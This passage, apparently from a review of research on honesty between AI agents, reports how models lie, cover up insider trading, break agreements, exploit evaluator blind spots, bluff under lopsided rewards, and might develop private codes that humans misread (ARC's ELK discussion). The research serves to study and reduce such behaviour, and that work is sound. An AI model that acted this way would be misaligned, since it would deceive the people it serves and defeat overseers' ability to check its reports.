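4. At each word (strictly, each token), the system compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next word.
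5. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The last three steps are called distillation. The loss at each position is

Σ student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

added up over all possible next words. Suppose the next word of a report on a trade must be "public" or "confidential". If the student gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.83. It falls to zero if the student matches the teacher.

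Distillation can correct mistakes that imitation doesn't cover. A model trained to imitate honest replies learns to continue text that is honest so far. If it starts a misleading reply of its own, it may have had little training in how to recover. Distillation uses the student model's own replies, so the teacher model can guide it from that point.

The table shows how often groups engaged in persistent deception, with 2,000 runs for each model at each stage.

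| Model | Before training | After imitation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8% | 18.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.7% | 51.7% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 52.3% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 54.3% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-70B | 53.4% | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.9% | 27.9% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62.9% | 26.5% | 3.8% |

Across all seven models, the rate fell from 62% to 30% and then 15% for groups, and from 31% to 16% and then 6% for single agents. The main text of *When Agents Collude* claims that distillation helped every model, alone and in groups, but the rate for groups of DeepSeek-Llama-8B rose from 10.8% to 11.7%. That increase is small enough to be chance, so the safest conclusion is that distillation made no clear difference for those groups.

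Training on a larger number of honest examples would probably not have worked as well as distillation. Onyame and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate all 19,800 examples and tested it under existential pressure. Groups engaged in persistent deception in 26% of runs, compared with 28% after training on the usual 10,000 examples and 7% after PACT. They made this comparison with only one model.

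The training made agents less likely to trade on the tip and more likely to admit it if they did. With neutral instructions and existential pressure, the share of groups that traded fell from 97% to 55%. Among those that traded, the share that persistently deceived the manager fell from about 90% to 64%. So after training, more than a third of all groups in this condition still traded on the tip and denied it. With ethical instructions, the rate of persistent deception fell from 80% to 3%.

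PACT did little harm to general ability. The largest drop on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning was 3.2 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics.

### What training rewarded and where it was tested

The percentages in the three studies measure different things, so we can't use them to tell which method is best. They do show that the results depend a great deal on what the training signal can detect.

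| Study | What the signal depends on | What remained | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | An estimate of the buyer's beliefs, compared with the facts | A rescaled score of 0.11, from 0.42 | Dialogues about the same kind of house |
| KnownLieBench, best method | Whether the agent gave the customer the right remedy | Lies in 40% of cases, from 51% | Cases in the same eight areas |
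| Onyame and colleagues | Honest replies, then an honest teacher's word choices | Persistent deception in 15% of group runs, from 62% | The task, and working in groups |

Each signal misses some false statements. A seller can offset a lie with enough useful facts, and a customer-service agent can invent a fee and still issue the refund. In distillation, nothing checks the student's statements against the world, so the student may also pick up the teacher's blind spots.

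Onyame and colleagues provide the best evidence that honesty training can carry over to a new task. But the test was partly familiar, because some of the honesty dataset trains models to admit earlier dishonesty, which is what the manager's final question tests. The fall in insider trading is stronger evidence, because the dataset contains no examples of it.

None of the studies tested whether the trained models stayed honest with a different kind of listener. The house buyer was always trusting, the customers in the training tests always started with medium trust, and the manager always asked the same question. Onyame and colleagues also don't report tests of groups that mixed trained and untrained agents. Companies whose agents work with other companies' agents would need to know whether an honest agent talks its colleagues out of a cover story or goes along with it.

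## Checks, sanctions, reputation and sceptical receivers

A marketplace can't retrain the agents that other companies send to it, so it can't reward them for accurate messages. But it can check some of their claims, fine an agent that lied, or warn that agent's future customers. These measures change what happens to an agent after it lies, but not the reward for its messages. The agents that haggled over groceries made one-off deals and faced none of these measures.

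### When a lie stops paying

Suppose a lie gains the sender *g*, an inspection exposes it with probability *q*, and exposure costs the sender *L*. The expected profit from lying is g − qL, so lying doesn't pay if

qL > g

The sender that earns 1 whenever a host stays up gains 1 by calling a compromised host "clean". If inspectors check 30% of the hosts reported clean and never miss an intruder, the penalty has to exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, to deter this lie, and it has to exceed 50 if they check only 2%.

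Exposure may also cancel the gain, for instance if the inspectors isolate the host at once. The sender then keeps *g* only if it escapes detection, and the condition becomes q(g + L) > g. With an inspection rate of 30%, a penalty of just over 2.3 times *g* is now enough.

Mistaken accusations raise the penalty needed to deter lying. If inspectors accuse an honest sender with probability *f*, the sender loses fL per report on average, and the condition becomes (q − f)L > g. With q = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the penalty in the first version has to exceed 5 instead of 3.3, and an honest sender loses at least 0.5 per report on average. A sender that can stay silent without penalty may prefer to do so, in which case the fines lead it to withhold information instead of lying.

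A very large penalty can in theory make up for rare inspections, but an agent that learns from experience may never encounter it. With an inspection probability of q = 0.01 and a penalty of L = 200, the average penalty per lie is 2, twice the gain from lying. Yet a sender that tells 50 lies in training has a 61% chance of never being caught, in which case its training will only have rewarded lying.

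The condition also fails if the liar can change its identity, because it can then escape any penalty larger than the cost of a new one. Suppose the penalty is 5, inspectors catch 30% of lies, and a new account costs 2. An exposed agent abandons its account and loses 2 instead of 5, so the expected loss from a lie falls from 1.5 to 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose", and that their owners can copy or repurpose them at will. A marketplace could take a deposit from every newcomer. If an exposed liar forfeited a deposit of 4, its expected loss would be at least 1.2, which is more than the gain.

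### Claims that a receiver can spot-check

Inspections are easier when the sender has to make claims that a program can check. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) proposes requiring such claims from agents that explain their decisions to one another. In the paper's test, GPT-4.1 plays both a trader and a risk manager who must approve the trader's proposals.

1. The trader proposes a trade and attaches four claims in a fixed format: whether the trade is a hedge or speculation, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price movements is within bounds, and how confident the trader is. It adds a short explanation in English.
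2. With probability *q*, the risk manager audits the proposal by comparing one or more of the claims with the truth.
3. It rejects a proposal that fails the audit. It also rejects borderline proposals that come without claims, whether or not it audits them.

The last rule penalises silence, so a trader can't avoid the audit by withholding its reasons. In an "explanatory equilibrium", agents keep giving such reasons because the reasons earn approval and the threat of an audit makes false ones unprofitable.

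Bańka and Chudziak focused on trades that were close to the limits but complied with them. Without claims, the risk manager approved about 9% of these trades when it never audited and none when it always audited. With claims, it approved more than 96% at every audit rate. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff per trade was 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without.

Most of this improvement follows from the rules, which required the risk manager to reject borderline trades without claims, so supplying claims was bound to help. The audits can't have caused the improvement, because approval was just as high without them.

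The audits matter more for the second question, whether the trader would lie to get a bad trade approved. Here Bańka and Chudziak use the version of the deterrence condition in which a caught liar loses its gain. The table applies this condition to their three tests, leaving out the small cost of writing an explanation. The audit rate was 30% in all three, so the risk manager could catch at most 30% of false claims.

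| Gain from approval | Penalty if caught | Share of lies it must catch | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

In the first two rows, lying should have been profitable, but hardly any bad trades got through. Bańka and Chudziak credit the audits, but a trader that responded only to its payoffs would still have lied. GPT-4.1 may tend not to lie even when lying is profitable, or it may have failed to identify the profitable choice. Bańka and Chudziak also report that deception increased when they removed the audits but kept the incentive to lie, though they give no figures for that case.

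When the risk manager checked all four claims, 26% of audits failed, but when it checked one claim at random, none did. This is also hard to explain, because checking one claim should have caught at least a quarter of the faulty reports. Perhaps the risk manager can detect some faults only by comparing claims. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that a single spot-check is enough to keep traders honest, but if no audit failed, no trader was penalised.

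### Punishing broken agreements

A sender can also mislead others about what it will do. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, built agents that used structured proposals, not English, to agree to limit each other's moves for a turn. Agents that made agreements and kept them did better than agents that couldn't negotiate.

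The researchers then introduced two kinds of agent that broke agreements. One accepted an agreement and then moved as though it hadn't. The other worked out its best move assuming its partner would keep the agreement. Both gained an advantage over agents that always kept their agreements.

Some honest agents defended themselves by no longer negotiating with a player that had broken an agreement. Others also changed their own moves to harm that player for the rest of the game, which reduced the advantage of breaking agreements much more than ending negotiations alone.

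Kramár and colleagues let an agent learn when to break agreements with agents that punish such breaches. It learned to do so only when the immediate gain was large and the victim had little power to retaliate. It kept more than 99.7% of its agreements, but the few it broke, mostly late in the game, gave it a slight advantage.

The deterrence condition explains this pattern. Everyone sees the moves in Diplomacy, so the victim always discovers a breach and *q* is 1. But *L* depends on how much of the game is left, and near the end there is too little time for revenge. A false report about a hidden state is harder to deter, since the victim may never learn that it was false. Punishing also puts the punisher at a disadvantage, because it has to use moves to harm another player. Kramár and colleagues warn that agents might therefore stop punishing, and suggest that repeated games or a reputation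 system could help.

### Ratings that follow an agent

With a reputation system, an agent that cheats one partner can lose the help of others it hasn't met. Learning to behave well is then difficult, because the reward comes much later and from somebody else. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a donation game. A donor decides how much to give, from 0 to 1. In most of the tests, each unit given lowers the donor's reward by 1 and raises the recipient's by 10. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, also from 0 to 1, which later partners can read.

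Their method calculates the whole chain from an action to its delayed reward.

1. The agent plays a number of games and records what the others gave and how they rated one another.
2. It trains small neural networks to predict each agent's gifts and ratings from this public record.
3. It replays the same sequence of meetings in simulation, with these networks standing in for the other agents.
4. It calculates how a slightly larger gift would change its rating, how that rating would change later partners' gifts, and how those gifts would change its total reward. It adjusts its policy accordingly, and does the same for the ratings it gives.

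Unlike DIAL, this method doesn't need access to the other agents' networks, because the agent builds its own model of them. It could therefore work between agents with different owners.

In the main test, the learner joined two agents with fixed policies. One never gave anything, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner earned 99% of a benchmark based on full cooperation, and in all 20 runs it varied both its gifts and its ratings with the circumstances. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods earned 69% to 80%, and in 30 runs they never learned to vary either. When each agent met each of the others only once in each role, the new method earned 79%. It still gave according to reputation but rated everybody the same, probably because it had less to gain from influencing a partner it wouldn't meet again.

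The ratings are themselves cheap talk, and the learner rated accurately only when accuracy benefited it. When the others gave in line with a partner's reputation, it learned to rate every donor near 1, however little the donor had given, because higher reputations made everyone more generous, including towards the learner. When the others followed stricter social norms, its ratings roughly matched the gifts. That result is less certain, because a summary table in the same work describes the best policy against those norms as a constant rating.

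The two stricter norms also let an agent refuse to help a known cheat without damaging its own reputation, which would be impossible if every refusal earned a bad rating. Under Simple Standing, a refusal counts against the donor only if the recipient was in good standing. Stern Judging also gives a bad rating to anyone who helps a recipient in bad standing. Lin and colleagues wrote these norms into the other agents, so their main results show how one newcomer can adapt to a working reputation system, not how such a system gets started.

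### Weighting messages by past performance

A receiver can also keep its own record of which senders have been useful. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each language model in a team a credibility score, which starts at a default such as 0.5. The team answers a question, and a coordinator gives more weight to agents with higher scores. A judge then rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates each agent's contribution to it. The update is

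new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating)

where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose η is 0.5 and an agent with a score of 0.5 contributed 40% of a completely wrong answer. Its score falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. An agent that gave the right answer but had no influence keeps its score, so the rule doesn't punish it for its teammates' mistake.

After five such failures, the first agent's score is about 0.16. If it could return under a new name with the default score of 0.5, its weight would roughly triple. Like fines, the method therefore needs some way to stop agents from changing identity.

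Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small models, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. In nearly every combination of model, task and team structure, accuracy was 5 to 51 percentage points higher when the coordinator saw credibility scores than when it didn't, but in one it was 7 points lower. On school mathematics, a simple majority vote did better than credibility scores, even though most of the agents were adversaries. The adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, and the judge often misidentified who had contributed what.

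The method depends heavily on this judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a three-billion-parameter model, the best team's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. On a sample of 50 coding problems, a single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved at most 16%. The researchers acknowledge that if a strong judge is available, it may be better to have the judge do the task itself.

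These experiments tested whether scoring agents protects the receiver, not whether it deters lying. The agents never saw their scores, so they could not game the system, but they had no reason to change their behaviour either. The adversaries also misbehaved from the start. A more patient one could give good answers until its score was high, then lie about the question that mattered most, and its score would fall only afterwards. Because the score measures useful contributions, an honest but weak agent loses credibility just as a liar does.

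### How suspicious a receiver should be

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether language models can identify a liar without such a system. In each run, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, each of which reported on part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any of them might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful listener could notice when one scout contradicted two others.

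Newer models generally did better. As the liar became less truthful, Claude Mythos 5's routing accuracy stayed near 85%, while some Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A listener that averaged all the reports would have let the liar influence every decision.

More suspicion would have helped the weaker models here, but it could make groups worse at Anthropic's other task. In that task, most groups chose wrongly when only one member knew each decisive fact. That member has to mention the fact and insist on it, and the others have to believe it without being able to confirm it.

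Suspicion can do harm by stopping agents from acting on an honest report. Suppose that, on the facts everyone knows, candidate A has a 75% chance of being the better choice. One agent has seen, and reports, a reference that would certainly exist if candidate B were better, but would have only a 10% chance of existing if A were. If the others trust this agent completely, the probability that B is better rises to 77%, and they choose B. If they think there is a 30% chance that the agent would claim to have seen the reference even if it had not, the probability rises only to 47%, and they stay with A.

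The two tasks call for different reactions to a report that no other agent confirms. In the scout task, other scouts have seen the same road, so their disagreement is evidence of a lie. The other agents in the group task have not seen the reference, so their silence about it is not evidence against it. A receiver that discounts every unusual report will catch the lying scout but ignore the decisive fact in the group task, so it should check whether the other agents could have known. Anthropic also argues that a single level of suspicion can't solve both problems. But Mythos 5 did well at both, which suggests that a capable receiver can learn to tell the situations apart. The group results don't show how much of the failure came from agents disbelieving what they were told and how much from agents never mentioning what they knew.

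### Noticing a betrayal and cooperating anyway

A receiver also has to act on its suspicion. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four language models play five rounds of a stag hunt. In each round, every player broadcast one word, then chose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunted the stag, each earned 10. A player that hunted a hare always earned 3, and one that hunted the stag without all the others earned nothing.

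In some games, a program replaced one of the models. It always broadcast "stag" and always hunted a hare. In the first round, the other players hunted the stag 98% of the time. This fell to 43% in the second round and stayed between 27% and 43% after that. Over the whole game, they chose the stag half the time and earned 1.5 per round, when hunting hares would have earned them 3.

Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares for good after the first betrayal, and averaged 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama usually didn't, and averaged 0.45. In one game, Qwen noted after four failures that the same player had hunted a hare every time, but hunted the stag again because the repeated friendly words might show growing trust.

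El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents detect the betrayal within a round but fail to adapt. The Qwen example supports this, though it is unclear how often the persistent models detected it. Across all the experiments, including those without a traitor, Qwen and Llama mentioned betrayal in 16% to 21% of their reasoning, compared with 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The traitor gained nothing by lying, because a hare earns 3 whatever the others do. The experiment therefore measures how receivers respond to a liar, not whether lying benefits the liar. The receivers also had no good remedy, because they needed all four players to cooperate and couldn't replace the traitor. A listener choosing a route, by contrast, can ignore one bad scout and still choose the right one.

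Too much suspicion lowers a player's expected payoff in the same game. If a player thinks each of the other three will independently hunt the stag with probability *p*, joining them is the better choice when 10p³ > 3, or when *p* is above about 67%. In one set of games, GPT-4o hunted a hare in the first round in 8 of 13 cases, before anyone had betrayed it. In one of these cases, everyone had promised to hunt the stag, but GPT-4o's stated reasoning was that differences in capitalisation might be a sign of uncertainty.

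El Mir and colleagues also ran games without a traitor in which some players couldn't see all the messages. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four players hunted the stag.

| Messages that a player could see | Players told what they could see | Players told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Those of two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central player's, except for the central player, who saw all | 0% | 80% |

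Players with two neighbours received the same messages in both versions, so the missing information can't explain the fall from 100% to 5%. El Mir and colleagues suggest that players who knew about the hidden messages began to worry about what the unseen players intended. The instructions may have encouraged this worry by telling players to consider what unseen players might have said and asking whether it was safe to cooperate. The other version also left out the number of players. A fairer test would mention the hidden messages without asking a leading question.

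## Why a reward for useful messages can miss honesty

Training agents with a team reward seems to be a way to make them honest without audits, fines or reputation systems, which take effort to run. If each agent holds part of the information and the team earns nothing without all of it, the agents have good reason to tell each other the truth.

1. An agent can act well for its team only if it has true information that its partners hold.
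2. Only true messages can give it that information.
3. Training that rewards team success will therefore make agents honest with one another.
4. Agents that have learned to be honest with their partners will also be honest with people.

The argument holds in the compromised host example when sender and receiver share a reward and the receiver believes the reports, because a false report lowers the reward for both. It is weaker in more complicated tasks.

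### Selection for honesty or for collaboration

Evolution offers some support for the idea that team success leads to honesty. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane explained how a gene for self-sacrifice can spread among relatives. If a person who carries the gene jumps into a river to save their child, they might have a one in ten chance of drowning. The child has an even chance of carrying the gene, so on average the act saves five copies for each one lost. For a first cousin, the advantage almost disappears. Agents that train as copies of one network are closer than parent and child because they share all their weights, so training can favour a policy in which an agent gives up its own reward to help a teammate.

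The same reasoning suggests that this pressure would at most make agents honest with one another, because the engineer who reads their reports doesn't share their weights.

Even within the team, training favours messages that help the agents collaborate on the task, and these are sometimes false. With the earlier losses of 5 points for leaving a compromised host running and 1 for isolating a clean one, isolating a host is worthwhile if the probability that it is compromised is above one in six. Suppose the coordinator is too cautious and isolates a host only if the defender reports more than 50%. A defender that believes the probability is 30% can report 60%, which cuts the team's expected loss from 1.5 points to 0.7. The defender therefore gains by misreporting even though the two agents share a reward. If the coordinator is also learning, it may correct its threshold and remove the reason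 to exaggerate, but a coordinator that has stopped learning will not.

### A team that didn't need its messages

A team can also succeed without sending messages if its members can get the missing information another way. Malenfant (2026) demonstrated this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a text game, usually for two agents.

1. Each agent sees its own case, a list of options with their values. One option is unsafe, but the agent can't see which.
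2. Each agent either answers a routine question for an immediate reward or pays to learn which option is unsafe in the other agent's case. It can't do both.
3. An agent that has paid may post an anonymous warning that names the case and the unsafe option.
4. Each agent chooses an option. The team succeeds only if both choose the most valuable safe option in their own case.

The score is 0.35 times the share of agents that answer the routine question correctly, plus 0.15 times the share that make the right final choice, plus 0.50 if the team succeeds, minus 0.10 times the share that pay for information. If both agents pay, warn each other and heed the warnings, the score is 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. If both answer the routine question correctly but make the wrong final choice, it is 0.35.

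Economists call it "moral hazard" when one party bears the burden of an effort that others can't observe and mostly benefit from. Malenfant isolated this problem by giving one agent a share α of the reward for team success and scripting its partner. If getting the information deducts *k* from the agent's reward, the agent's net gain from getting it is α − 0.35 − *k*. When α is 0.5 and *k* is 0.10, the agent gains 0.05. If *k* rises to 0.20, it loses 0.05, although the team would still benefit.

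GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely, never paying when the gain was slightly negative and always paying when it was slightly positive. For a model like Sol, how the designer divides the reward therefore determines whether there is anything to report. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, even though both understood the payoffs perfectly. Their explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

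Malenfant then tried to improve the agents with GEPA, a method that changes a model's instructions but not its weights. The model reads records of its earlier games with their scores and proposes better instructions. For Muse Spark 1.1, one of Meta's models, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which an agent paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Malenfant had deliberately made the most valuable option the unsafe one in every game without telling the agents, and they had found the pattern. All three sets of instructions that GEPA produced for Muse contained the rule to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and choose the next best. A team that follows this rule and also answers the routine questions can score 1.00, whereas the most a team can score by paying for information and sharing it is 0.55.

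To confirm the explanation, Malenfant kept the new instructions and changed the cases. When an option's safety was unrelated to its value, team success fell to 12.5%, because the rule works only if the most valuable option happens to be unsafe in both cases. When the least valuable option was always unsafe, following the rule meant rejecting the right choice every time, and success fell to 0%. Muse with its original instructions succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games respectively, so the changes had not made the games harder.

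Before the changes, Claude Opus 4.8 also reached 100% with each of three sets of instructions, so nobody could have told the teams apart by their success rates. One set led it to pay for information at every opportunity, and it kept succeeding after the changes. The other two led it to use the rule, and its success rate collapsed as Muse's had.

The agents that followed the rule had stopped finding things out and telling each other, and none of them had to lie. Malenfant planted the regularity, so the experiment doesn't show how often teams discover such shortcuts elsewhere. But many tasks contain regularities. The network defenders, for example, faced an attacker that followed a fixed script.

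### Giving credit for what a message changes

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, rewards an agent for information that improves the outcome. GEPA still proposes the instructions, but CREDIT evaluates them differently.

1. The system makes four versions of each game. They look identical to the agents, but differ in which of the two most valuable options is unsafe in each case.
2. In each version, it plays the game once with an agent paying for information and again with each alternative open to that agent.
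3. It subtracts the best score without the information from the score with it.
4. The agent's credit is the smallest of the four differences, or zero if that is negative. An agent that didn't pay in all four versions gets no credit.
5. Once a set of instructions passes checks on whether the agents obtain and use information, the system ranks it by the average of its lowest game score and the agents' mean credit.

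Suppose one agent pays for information and uses it to warn the other, which would otherwise choose wrongly. The team scores 0.55 with the warning and 0.20 without it, so paying for the information raises the score by 0.35. If the other agent would have guessed right anyway, the team would score 0.775 without the warning, so paying for the information lowers the score by 0.225.

Using four versions removes most of the advantage of guessing, and looking at the worst version removes the rest. The table assumes that agents that don't pay for information answer their routine questions correctly.

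| What both agents do | Score in the original games | Average over the four versions | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, warn and heed the warnings | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Assume the most valuable option is unsafe | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The training also proceeds in stages. The agents first learn to pay for information, then to pass it on exactly, then to act on a correctly worded warning, and finally to do all three together. In the second stage, the system compares warnings with the facts, so CREDIT partly relies on an ordinary reward for accuracy. This comparison should also make it harder for the agents to develop a private code.

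With CREDIT, Muse and Opus obtained the information, passed it on and succeeded in every test game, including those with changed cases. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B agents paid for information 99% of the time but often failed to pass it on or act on it. Their teams succeeded in 42% of the original games, compared with 3% after GEPA alone.

Opus kept paying and warning even in the games where the least valuable option was unsafe, although its information never improved on the best alternative in those games. That looks more like a standing policy than a response to reward. However, Opus was following instructions written for this purpose and had nothing to gain from a false warning. CREDIT also needs a designer who knows the hidden facts and can replay each game, which is usually possible only in a simulation.

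### Codes that a person would misread

Partners can also rely on messages that are literally false. If everyone on a team swaps "clean" and "compromised", the team still earns the same reward for useful messages. Neither that reward nor peer prediction can detect the swap.

*ELK prize results*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022, discusses this problem for systems that answer people's questions. ARC had offered prizes for methods of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting a model to report information it has about facts that people can't check. ARC's original report considered a model that predicts what cameras will show. Someone could tamper with the cameras so that all seems well, and the model may have the information to recognise this when a person watching the pictures doesn't. A second model, the reporter, has to tell the person what is really happening.

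Several entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help another AI with a task, such as predicting later observations or protecting the cameras. They hoped that a plain description of events would be the most useful answer.

ARC objected that the two models could develop a code. The reporter could send information through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose there are 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions of this kind, and the true answer to each is "no" 99% of the time. Honest answers carry only about 1.6 bits of information in total, while arbitrary ones can carry 20. A reporter rewarded for informing its partner would do better to use its answers as code than to answer truthfully.

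Designers can make this harder by limiting the choice of words, requiring the answers to be consistent with one another, or penalising answers that vary too much. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, in *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, favoured the last of these but conceded that it doesn't solve the general problem. The reporter could still use as its code the choice among complete and consistent stories that fit everything the person can see. Those stories could differ on whether anyone has tampered with the cameras, which is what the person wants to know.

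ARC described this more elaborate code as an additional pessimistic assumption, because it may not be practical to compute. ARC still awarded prizes to proposals that only this objection could defeat. These arguments are hypothetical, and ARC didn't train any models to test them.

Another entry, *ELK sub: note taking in internal rollouts*, replied that several agents trained together would all settle on ordinary human meanings. Some evidence supports part of this. Condorelli and Furlan's randomly matched agents did converge on one code, but their symbols had no human meaning to begin with. Calvano and colleagues' sender tended to adopt the natural vocabulary when some receivers took messages at face value. Training with varied partners may therefore produce a common language, but having some partners who read it as English probably helps keep it close to English.

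### When a reward for truth produces honesty

A designer could reward true answers instead of useful ones. Friedl and colleagues argue that this favours honesty if the evaluator never makes a mistake. An agent that earns a reward only for true answers does best to give the answer it considers most likely, even if it is poorly informed. In their example, a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time. If an infallible video check rewards every correct call, the referee's best policy is to follow the assistants, which keeps the referee honest even when a call is wrong.

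Actual evaluators make mistakes, and it matters whether an agent can predict them. Suppose an evaluator of reports about hosts reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, and an agent earns 1 for agreeing with it. If the agent believes that a host is compromised with probability *p*, it expects

- 0.1 + 0.8p for reporting "compromised"
- 0.9 − 0.8p for reporting "clean"

Reporting "compromised" earns a higher expected reward if *p* is above 50%, so honesty is still the agent's best choice. Random errors do harm only if they are frequent enough. If the evaluator missed 60% of intrusions at random, an agent that was certain of an intrusion would expect a reward of 0.4 for reporting it and 0.6 for reporting "clean".

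An evaluator's predictable errors do harm even if they are rare, because an agent can learn to repeat them. Friedl and colleagues call an agent "robustly capable" if it finds the best policy for its reward however conditions change. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent imitates the evaluator and is therefore dishonest. Greater capability makes this problem worse, because a weaker agent might not learn the pattern in the evaluator's mistakes.

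If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, imitation is possible but not certain. The same reasoning applies to any two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

A team reward can leave this kind of ambiguity. As long as partners respond sensibly to the truth, "tell your partner the truth" and "tell your partner whatever makes it act well" lead to the same messages. The messages differ for the overcautious coordinator, and they may differ for a person whose reactions the agent has learned to predict.

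However, the theorem about learnable mistakes doesn't apply directly to teams, because it assumes that an answer affects only the agent's own reward, and a message to a partner changes what the partner does. Friedl and colleagues assume a shared language, so their positive results don't rule out the private codes that worried ARC.

Friedl and colleagues also distinguish their problem from the design of scoring rules. A proper scoring rule gives an agent a reason to be honest while the score applies. They want training to produce an agent that answers people's questions honestly even when its answers aren't scored.

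### A reward that teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested what happens when an evaluator can check one answer but not the other. In one task, a model judges whether a short program is correct. If it writes "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and the evaluator can test that input. If it writes "correct", no test can prove it right. The reward is

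- *b* for writing "correct", whether or not the program works
- *r* for writing "buggy" with an input that exposes the fault
- 0 for writing "buggy" with an input that doesn't

On a faulty program, writing "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding such inputs. Honesty therefore pays more on average if

pr/b > 1

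One model had a success rate of 0.735, so with b = 1, honest attempts earn more reward only if *r* is above 1.36. A network defender would be in a similar position if it had to support every intrusion report with evidence, while nobody could prove that a host was clean. A team reward can create the same imbalance if the team isn't penalized for undetected intrusions in training.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on code, on logic puzzles and on school mathematics, where bluffing means writing "I don't know". No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the items where bluffing pays. Below 1, most runs collapsed, but some recovered because the models became better at finding evidence and *p* rose.

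A test of this explanation compared the evaluator with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. In logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four evaluator runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. It collapsed in all four lottery runs. Both methods gave the same average reward at the start, but only the evaluator's rose as the evidence improved.

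Two complications affect how a designer should set the reward. First, some of the programs are correct, and training on these makes the model write "correct" more often about faulty ones too. On code, honesty fell nearly to zero at first even when pr/b was 1.25. Second, a very large reward for exposing faults makes the model wrongly call correct programs faulty more often. When pr/b was 3, two code models came to accept only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before the training.

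A generous reward can still be useful early on. For harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers with valid proof, which raised the success rate. They then switched to a reward that would have favoured bluffing at the original success rate. In three runs, honesty never fell below 67%. When models were trained on the second reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended between 20% and 47%.

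A wrong verdict could be a mistake rather than a bluff, so the researchers also looked inside ten collapsed models that had trained on logic puzzles. The puzzles ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts, and these models had learned to claim that it nearly always does. The researchers used a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity from before this training. In the collapsed models, it still scored a puzzle whose conclusion follows above one whose conclusion doesn't 92% to 99% of the time. The models therefore still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle internally, even though their answers no longer showed it. But their internal activity had also shifted, and with its original cut-off the classifier mislabelled 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion doesn't follow. The results support calling the answers bluffs, though less clearly than if the classifier had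 kept giving the right labels.

The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each result on code comes from a single run. The models also worked alone, so the comparison with teams of agents is an analogy.

### From partners to people

Even if team training makes agents honest with one another, they may not be equally honest with people. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), the collaborative self-play study in which language models with different search tools answer questions together. Rewarding the group for correct answers also improved how well individual models, when working alone, used tools and judged when not to answer. But the study didn't test whether the models would lie to a person when a lie would benefit them.

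The language that agents develop together may not carry over to people either. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of models developed shared ways of describing things, but mixed pairs did not. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write more like people. The models' messages became about as short as people's and somewhat more accurate, but their wording did not clearly become more like their human partners'. An agent could therefore describe a network honestly in terms that its usual partners understand but an engineer misreads.

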